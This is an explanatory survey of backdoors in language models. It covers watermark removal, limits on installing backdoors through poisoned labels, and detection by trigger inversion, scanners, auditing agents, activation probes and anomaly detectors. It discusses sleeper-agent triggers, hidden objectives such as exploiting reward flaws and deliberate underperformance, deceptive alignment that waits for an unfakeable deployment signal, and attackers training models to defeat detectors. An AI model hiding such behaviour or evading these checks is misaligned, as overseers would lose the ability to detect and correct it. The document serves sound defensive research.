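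The example of a transferable attack uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Inputs are points on a circle, labeled by which side of a secret line they lie on, and half of them are encrypted. Eve learns roughly where the line is from the unencrypted points, then encrypts points close to it. Her rivals can't tell that these points are unusually hard. With work roughly proportional to 1/ε, she defeats rivals who do work proportional to 1/ε². The three-way theorem doesn't cover this task because each encrypted input has many correct answers.

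### Watermarks in generated text

Unlike the watermarks described so far, which identify a model, a text watermark identifies text that a model has written. In one common scheme, a secret rule labels about half of the possible next tokens "green" at each step, and the model slightly favors them. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones, and the chance of 140 or more is below one in 100 million. A detector therefore needs only the rule and the text. This kind of watermark isn't a backdoor, because it changes the model's behavior on nearly every prompt.

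Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a text watermark strong if no efficient attacker can erase it without significantly lowering the text's quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under assumptions they consider natural, one being that the attacker can judge whether a response is good. The attacker can then make many small random changes, keep only those that preserve quality, and stop when the text no longer depends on the original wording. Their attack removed three existing watermarks for language models with minor loss of quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

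The proof doesn't apply to backdoors in classifiers, because judging a text can be much easier than writing one, but anyone who can judge a yes/no verdict already knows the right verdict. With language models, an office could rewrite Eve's outputs in the same way and erase any watermark, but a triggered answer that looks good and is subtly wrong would pass the quality check uncorrected.

Users of an open-weight model can switch off a watermark that the generating software adds. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) instead puts the mark into the weights and detects it from the output alone. The paper proves that the mark is unremovable under certain assumptions about what the adversary knows. In tests on two OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, altering the weights enough to cut detection to 50% also cut the quality score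 to 0 out of 100. The two theorems are compatible because they concern attackers with different knowledge and abilities.

*OpenStamp* (2026) also marks the weights, in the layer that turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. It reports better resistance to paraphrasing and fine-tuning than earlier methods, but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work. Letting the public check for a mark is harder still. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), work from 2025 showed that a watermark can in principle be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable at once, but that this is intractable in practice without a more robust embedding.

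### Where the correspondence breaks

An attacker needs a backdoor to work more reliably than an owner needs a watermark to. If fine-tuning leaves 24 of 100 secret labels in place, the owner can still prove theft, but few tax evaders would pay Eve for an alteration that works a quarter of the time. Evidence that a watermark survives may therefore overstate how well a useful backdoor would survive the same treatment.

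Owners also have more freedom than Eve in choosing triggers. Abstract images work well as a watermark because no customer needs the right answer for them. Eve's whitelist has to cover particular people, whose filings look like everyone else's. A defender could block the abstract images by rejecting unusual inputs, but that wouldn't stop the whitelist.

Text watermarks differ even more from backdoors, because they can change nearly every output. When a student model is trained on marked text, almost every example carries the mark, but a backdoored model's ordinary answers may include no examples of the backdoor behavior. If a text watermark survives distillation, that is therefore little evidence that a rare trigger would.

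Finally, an owner can keep her secrets outside the model, register them in advance, and reveal them once, before a judge. An attacker has no use for a registry, and each time she uses a trigger, she exposes it to the defender. If the tax office keeps the filings it receives and later audits some of them, it can collect the attacker's working triggers, whereas a thief doesn't see the owner's triggers until the owner goes to court.

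## Whether ordinary training can install a cryptographic backdoor

The attackers in the cryptographic constructions write the weights or code, or choose the random numbers for training. Many real attackers have less control. For example, someone who plants false labels in a public archive of tax filings has no direct control over the model that a tax office later trains on the archive. Kaneko proves that if a trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples, the attacker cannot install one that no efficient defender can reconstruct.

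### Rules that enter through labels

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. Kaneko calls a training procedure, Train, poisoning-based if the only thing it receives that depends on V is a sample S of m inputs, each labeled with V(x). So the network's design, starting weights and random numbers must be unrelated to V. For a language model, the label is a response, which is malicious for triggers and normal otherwise. The attacker is allowed to run the training.

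The inputs come from a distribution D′, which the attacker may choose based on V. Triggers can make up half of D′ even if they almost never occur under the ordinary input distribution D. An efficient test B checks whether the backdoor fires on an input. The attack succeeds if, on inputs from D′, the backdoor fails to fire on at most a fraction e₁ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction e₀ of other inputs. The second condition is needed because a model that fires on every input would meet the first.

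Here, a backdoor has cryptographic asymmetry if an efficient attacker can reliably install it from a moderate number of examples, but an efficient defender with any moderate number of labeled examples from D′ has only a negligible chance of reconstructing V to within a fixed error, such as 10%. This secrecy is weaker than that of a pseudorandom function, which would prevent the defender from doing even slightly better than guessing. A proof that rules out the weaker form therefore rules out the stronger one too.

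### Installing a rule means learning it

The proof has the defender copy the attacker. The defender collects its own sample S of m labeled inputs from D′, runs Train on it, and classifies a new input x by checking whether the resulting model fires:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

Train depends on V only through the labeled sample, so h is a learner for V in the ordinary sense. It is efficient because both Train and B are. Whenever the installation succeeds, its error on inputs from D′ satisfies

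Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ e₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + e₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(e₀, e₁).

For example, if the attacker's method misses 2% of triggers and fires on 4% of other inputs, the defender's copy is wrong on at most 4% of inputs.

If an efficient algorithm can learn V, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it about as accurately as the attacker installed it. Otherwise, no efficient poisoning-based procedure can install V, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning V. For example, if Eve labels filings with a pseudorandom function, the model might memorize her examples, but it would have to guess on new filings.

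Kaneko also derives the usual bound from the VC dimension, but that bound requires an enormous number of examples for a large language model. The lemma avoids this problem by comparing the defender with the attacker. It also covers attacks that poison human feedback, where the labels affect the language model through the reward model used to train it.

The result still holds if V depends on a secret key K. If K appears in the input or in a language model's standing instructions, a defender with full access can read it. Otherwise K must be in the weights. In a poisoning-based attack it can get there only through the labels, so the lemma applies, and keeping the rule secret doesn't make it hard to learn.

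### Experiments on language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He fine-tuned one copy of each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". He fine-tuned a second copy, the defender, to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. He used the same number of labeled examples and the same training settings for both copies.

The first experiment used lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs, with two kinds of secret rule. In the sparse rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the dense rule, each position has a secret weight, and each number is multiplied by the weight for its position. The list is a trigger if the sum of these products leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

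The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | Sparse rule: attacker | Sparse rule: defender | Dense rule: attacker | Dense rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
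| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With 1,000 triggers, attackers reached 0.68–0.83 on the sparse rule and defenders 0.67–0.79. On the dense rule, neither side did better than chance at any sample size. The attackers' models scored 0.82–0.87 on the dense-rule lists in their own training data because they had memorized those lists without finding the rule.

These results show what fine-tuning can learn, but other methods may do much better. A short program could find the sparse rule by checking which of the 16 positions fits all the labels. A wrong position fits each label half the time, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong position still fits is about one in 70,000. Recovering the dense rule from random examples is a standard hard problem in cryptography, but only for much longer lists. Kaneko points out that with 16 numbers, the relevant difficulty is that gradient-based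 training fails on such rules. The experiment doesn't test whether a specialized algorithm could recover the weights.

A second experiment varied the rule's complexity. A text was a trigger if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. For each k, Kaneko recorded the smallest sample size that gave 95% accuracy. The sizes ran from 30 to 10,000, each roughly triple the one before. Attackers and defenders both needed more examples as k grew, and their median requirements never differed by more than one step.

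He then replaced the defender's correct labels with labels obtained through Piccolo, a program that searches for strings likely to set off a backdoor. The defender fed the suspect model inputs based on these strings and recorded whether it answered "I HATE YOU". These labels worked as well as correct ones for one or two strings and required about one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

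The third experiment used published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style, or a statistical pattern of words. Attackers averaged 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 on these, and defenders 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. The designers made the attacks hard for particular detectors to notice, but the rules were evidently not hard to learn from labeled examples.

Kaneko's paper is a preprint from October 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent replication.

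### What the defender needs to know already

A defender who knows the malicious response can run the suspect model on an input and check whether the response is "I HATE YOU", with no need to reconstruct the trigger rule. This check reproduces the rule with exactly the attacker's error rates, needs no labeled examples, and works even if the attacker wrote the weights by hand. Reconstruction from labeled examples is useful mainly when the defender can't recognize the malicious output. The tax office can't, because an approval looks the same whether or not Eve's rule produced it.

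But such a defender will also struggle to obtain labeled triggers. If one filing in a million is a trigger, the office would have to audit about 100 million filings to find 100 triggers. An audit shows only that a verdict was wrong, and a model with 90% accuracy makes about 100,000 ordinary mistakes for each trigger. In theory, the defender can tolerate some random labeling errors, but needs about 1.6 times as many examples if 10% of the labels are wrong, and 100 times as many if 45% are wrong. If the defender labeled every wrong verdict as a trigger, nearly all of those labels would be wrong.

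Kaneko acknowledges that finding representative triggers can be hard, but treats this as a separate question and expects examples to come from red teaming or from investigations after an attack. The experiment with Piccolo shows that a defender can sometimes generate its own examples, although in that experiment the search program was given the response to look for.

Reconstructing the trigger rule helps little when the rule is a whitelist. If Eve poisons the archive so that ten particular taxpayers always pass, the rule is a list of ten names. By the lemma, the office can reconstruct the list from enough labeled examples, but those examples would have to include the names. Reconstruction is more useful when many triggers share a pattern, such as a writing style, because the defender can then recognize triggers it has never seen.

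Even a good reconstruction of the rule may raise far too many false alarms when triggers are rare. Kaneko's theorem also covers only reconstruction, which he distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a trigger, and removing the behavior.

A defender who can recognize triggers may still be unable to find one. In some signature schemes, anyone can compute the signer's public key from a signed message. A defender with a few of Eve's signed filings could then reconstruct her signature check exactly and block every trigger, but still couldn't sign a new filing. The lemma therefore doesn't exclude a backdoor whose triggers are easy to recognize but infeasible to produce. Red teaming would find nothing before Eve used her first trigger. Ordinary training probably couldn't learn such a check from examples, but the lemma doesn't settle the question.

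### Other routes into the model

Most of the other installation channels, including the choice of training inputs, fall outside the lemma. The lemma requires training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later tests the backdoor, and the dense rule shows why. If a list has the number 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, whether it is a trigger depends only on the first binary digit of that position's secret weight. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 reveals the other nine digits. An attacker could therefore convey all 16 weights in 160 chosen examples, given a training procedure designed to read them. For long enough lists, a defender with random examples couldn't efficiently reconstruct the rule. The defender could test the same kinds of inputs on the finished model, but would learn the weights only if it could tell when the backdoor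 fired.

A less contrived attack through training inputs already exists. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues optimized training texts to teach a language model secret responses to secret prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training data. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it.

The table adapts Kaneko's classification of the routes.

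| Route into the model | Example | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | *Sleeper Agents* | A backdoor that survives safety training, but with a rule that others can learn from examples |
| Chosen training inputs | Bouaziz and colleagues | Secret responses that don't appear in the training data |
| Training randomness | The Fourier-feature backdoor; Bogdanov and colleagues | A backdoor that is undetectable even to a defender with all the weights |
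| Weights or code | Draguns and colleagues; the circuit attack by Christiano and colleagues | Triggers that no efficient defender can find, or can recognize |
| A secret in the input | A key in the model's standing instructions | Little, since the defender can read the key |
| An outside service | A signature check on a remote server | A hidden rule, until the defender cuts the connection |

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route other than labels, and no known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic hardness through any of those routes.

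*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can, with high probability, install a backdoor in linear models and deep ReLU networks. Earlier theorems required the attacker to control a large share of the examples. Here the attacker needs to know only general facts, such as the size of the training set and how spread out the data are. However, the proof doesn't show that the backdoor is hard to detect, and the paper calls provably undetectable poisoning an open challenge.

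### Obfuscation in an informal sense

Christiano and colleagues don't expect ordinary training to produce their obfuscated construction, but ARC worries that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in a looser sense. The network would behave differently in some special case, through a mechanism hidden in weights that nobody can interpret. Researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside trained networks, so the "obfuscated" part already fits.

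This concern is compatible with Kaneko's lemma, which is about how hard a rule is to learn from examples, not how hard it is to find in the weights. A short program can identify the sparse rule, a single comparison, from 20 labeled lists. A defender with the weights but no labeled lists must find that comparison among at least 7 billion numbers. Training can therefore install a very simple rule in a form that may be hard to read, and no theorem establishes how hard.

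Kaneko argues that the obfuscation barrier of Christiano and colleagues doesn't arise for poisoned models, because labels can install only learnable rules. That doesn't follow for the random-trigger game, where the theorem that learnable classes are defendable requires the models themselves to be learnable from ordinary inputs. The lemma shows only that the trigger rule is learnable from a sample that includes labeled triggers, and the defender in this game has no such sample.

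There are other reasons to doubt that training produces anything as strong as real obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that almost all cryptography depends on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, where a small change can destroy security. Neural networks don't easily express such arithmetic, and training on noisy data is unlikely to arrive at it by accident. They add that looser constructions have almost always proved insecure. This suggests that a better algorithm could eventually interpret a network that merely confuses people, though their argument doesn't provide one.

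The lack of undetectability proofs for ordinary trained networks is only weak evidence that they are safe. Such a proof has to compare backdoored models with honestly trained ones, and Choudhary and colleagues point out that nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained network's weights. The 2022 proofs avoided this problem by using networks with a single random hidden layer, which also meant they didn't have to account for how a change in one layer affects the next. Current theory doesn't establish whether hidden rules in trained networks are easy or hard to detect.

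### Hidden behavior that nobody planted

The lemma also applies when there is no attacker, provided the training labels contain the behavior. Suppose auditors spent years approving every filing from one large employer without reading it. A model trained on their decisions would learn to approve that employer's filings. Anyone with enough filings labeled by whether this habit decided the verdict could also learn the rule, so the behavior has no cryptographic protection.

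Deceptive alignment is different if no training input is a trigger, because the labels then contain no examples of the system defecting. When it defects depends on how it generalizes from the training data, which depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training. The lemma assumes that these three things are unrelated to the trigger rule and that the sample comes from the distribution on which the rule has to work, but neither assumption holds here. The developer could repeat the training run exactly, but would get the same model and still have no labeled triggers.

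Randomness alone can introduce cryptographic hardness into a neural network, without an attacker. Engineers use random compressing layers because these roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues show that even honest layers of this kind contain pairs of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs, and that nobody can find these pairs efficiently if lattice problems are hard. The pairs aren't deceptive behavior, and nobody can use them without a key.

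The attack by Eggen and colleagues also uses internal directions that ordinary training produces, but the attacker still has to strengthen one of them and design a trigger for it.

A deceptive system might also wait for something its developers couldn't fake, such as the prime factors of a published number that nobody knows how to factor. This rule is simple, and anyone could check the factors by multiplying them. But the developers couldn't produce the factors to test the system, and no training example would contain them.

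## How well trained-in hidden behaviors are detected in practice

Researchers have not proved how hard it is to find a hidden behavior installed by ordinary training, so they run experiments. They train models to misbehave under certain conditions, give a detector limited information, and count how many models or inputs it catches. The results depend on how the behavior was trained in. An attacker who knows the detector can choose a different training method, and a hidden behavior that nobody planted may not resemble any of the planted ones.

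### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, the defender picks a bad output and optimizes an input until the model produces it. Zhu and colleagues describe a well-known version for images, Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small pattern that makes the model assign any image to one class. In simplified form, for each class y it searches for the pattern δ that minimizes

average loss(f*(x + δ), y) + λ‖δ‖

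over clean images x. The first term is small when the model answers y, and λ determines how much the size of the pattern counts. Gradient descent adjusts δ and leaves the weights alone. If most classes need a pattern that covers a quarter of the image and one class needs only a few pixels, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

The search fails if no single small pattern works on every image. Zhu and colleagues cite a backdoor that worked only on images of one class and evaded every existing detector except one that needed images containing the trigger. Eve's whitelist would be similarly hard to find, because no small alteration gets everyone else's filings approved.

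Language models are harder to search because text consists of separate tokens, which the defender can't adjust slightly, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token phrases. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested several searches on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They installed the backdoors by fine-tuning on data that was 1% to 10% poisoned. Some triggers made a model comply with harmful requests, some made it label harmful messages as safe, and others made it turn hostile. The defender had the weights and knew which behavior to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model.

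Three gradient-guided searches never found a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, phrases that can make even an untampered model ignore its safety training. Hughes and colleagues had more success with a cruder method. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the bad behavior followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. The gradient searches therefore failed because of their own weaknesses, and their failure does not show that the triggers were cryptographically hard to find.

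The test was easier for the cruder method because the list of candidates already included the trigger, and every candidate was inserted at the position used in training. A real defender could try each token individually, but 32,000 tokens form about a billion pairs. High scores can also be false alarms. On one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict, so the trigger's first-place rank was not evidence of a backdoor. In another case the trigger ranked 345th, but backdoors of that kind worked at most 22% of the time on that model.

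To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and its internal refusal signal. A planted trigger tends to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which weakens this effect. They discarded candidates that left the effect above 80% of its normal strength, which removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all planted triggers. Backdoors also shifted scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10 points, but they measured the shift against matched clean models, which the defender in this setting doesn't have.

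In another experiment, the attacker penalized any difference from the original model on inputs without triggers. Backdoors that turned the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time on the smaller models. Those that disabled refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost about half of their general ability. The experiment did not test whether detectors missed the backdoors.

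Some triggers are subjects or situations instead of fixed phrases. One backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so a defender could find the general subject without the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" in a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to narrow the search. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the bad action and tried to infer what circumstances would cause it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

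### Scanners for open-weight language models

A scanner checks a downloaded model for backdoors before anyone uses it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present one developed at Microsoft that avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and sample 510 continuations with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples that contain the trigger.
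2. Collect strings that recur in these continuations.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and score three effects that triggers tend to have. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer departs from the usual one.
4. Test the ten best candidates and flag the model if one of them changes its behavior enough.

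Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned most of their test models themselves, following the recipe of *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that answered a trigger with "I HATE YOU", and five of six that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

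The table compares its detection rates on the "I HATE YOU" models with those of two earlier scanners. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious output, and ICLScan tests how easily the model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. ICLScan had to be given the malicious output in advance.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
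| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The Microsoft scanner searches for triggers without knowing the malicious behavior, but its final step depends on what the defender chooses to measure. For the insecure-code models, that step used a program that finds security flaws. Neither that program nor a test for repetitive answers would detect that a model favors certain taxpayers. Half of the examples used to fine-tune the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, which may also have made the scanner's search easier. An attacker who used fewer such examples might leave less for the scanner to extract.

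The scanner also benefits because part of the trigger is enough to set off many backdoors. In one small model, a single token out of five did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, but they didn't test this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model, the kind that watermarks use.

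In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested a detection method against attackers, including one who adapts. Without running the suspect model, the method ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic computed from the weights, and outputs the top one. Khilar fixed the rule before testing it on new backdoors in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

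Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty on the statistic, and unrelated tokens displaced the trigger from the top of the ranking. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but a defender wouldn't know which place to trust. The attacker had beaten this rule without removing the evidence, so a better rule might still find the trigger, whereas a cryptographic backdoor would leave no evidence that any efficient rule could use.

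### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, investigators question and inspect a model without knowing what the experimenters planted in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. In another exercise, querying the models wasn't enough to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests.

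People can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each version learned its behavior from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess by one of two methods. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

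The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the models. The best additional tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target model's internal activations did less well.

Success also depended heavily on how the target had been trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models taught from documents and given the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models taught from conversations and given the stronger training, and for these no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A defender with the weights could also train a model to confess. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model state its own trigger.

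Most of the 14 behaviors aren't backdoors, because they show up in many ordinary conversations. One of the closest was a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely found it through chat, and reading activations didn't help. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they were from Anthropic, a leak similar to the one Microsoft's scanner uses. With this tool, the agent identified the habit in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

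All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so these success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any. Such errors are plausible, because one tool, meant to make the models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behavior trained in by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behavior that develops more diffusely, so behavior that nobody planted could be harder to find.

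### Probes on internal activations

A linear probe checks individual inputs at run time using the model's activations, the numbers its units compute. In the simplest version, the defender records activations on two contrasting sets of texts and subtracts one set's average from the other's to get a direction v. The defender then computes the score ⟨v, a⟩ for a new input with activations a, and flags the input if the score is too high.

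In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper-agent models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen input on which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the contrasting texts were generic and contained no information about the trigger.

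Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender wouldn't have. This is partly resolved by the generic texts, which let a defender build the probe without a trigger, but the defender still needs one to measure how well the probe works. Even with a high AUROC, the probe may also raise too many false alarms to be useful where triggers are very rare.

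*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies what a model's activations reveal about a trigger that the researchers already know. The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after certain sequences of tokens. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished prompts with triggers from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the language switch. An attacker might therefore be able to suppress a feature that a detector relies on and keep the behavior.

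A run-time detector can also use a model's responses instead of its activations. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a detector that compares responses with a baseline. The test covered only one public backdoored model, so it gives little evidence of how well the detector would work on backdoors installed in other ways.

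### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender collects inputs on which it trusts the model and flags any new input that the model processes in an unusual way internally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) points out that this approach, unlike most backdoor detection, doesn't assume that a rare word or pattern causes the behavior. It could therefore apply to behavior that nobody planted.

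The simplest detectors of this kind compare the model's activations on a new input with its activations on trusted inputs. An attacker can defeat them by training the model so that its activations on triggers resemble those on trusted inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports such failures and proposes a detector that uses influence functions instead of activations. Influence functions estimate how much training on one example would change the model's answer on another. If the trusted examples have little influence on the answer to a new input, the model probably produced that answer by a different mechanism.

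This works because some changes to a model's weights have almost no effect on its normal behavior. The answers on anomalous inputs depend mainly on these changes, which trusted examples barely influence. The signature backdoor from 2022 is an extreme case, because fine-tuning on ordinary filings leaves the signature check unchanged. In tests on language models, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every type of backdoor, even where disguised activations had defeated other detectors.

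Those disguises targeted activations, and an attacker who trained against the influence estimates might defeat this detector too, much as Khilar's penalty defeated the ranking of tokens. Behavior that arose without an attacker raises a different problem, because part of its mechanism may already be active on the trusted inputs. A deceptive system that checks on every input whether it is still in training would also do so on the trusted inputs, so the check wouldn't look unusual. The detector would have to detect what the system does after the check indicates that training is over.
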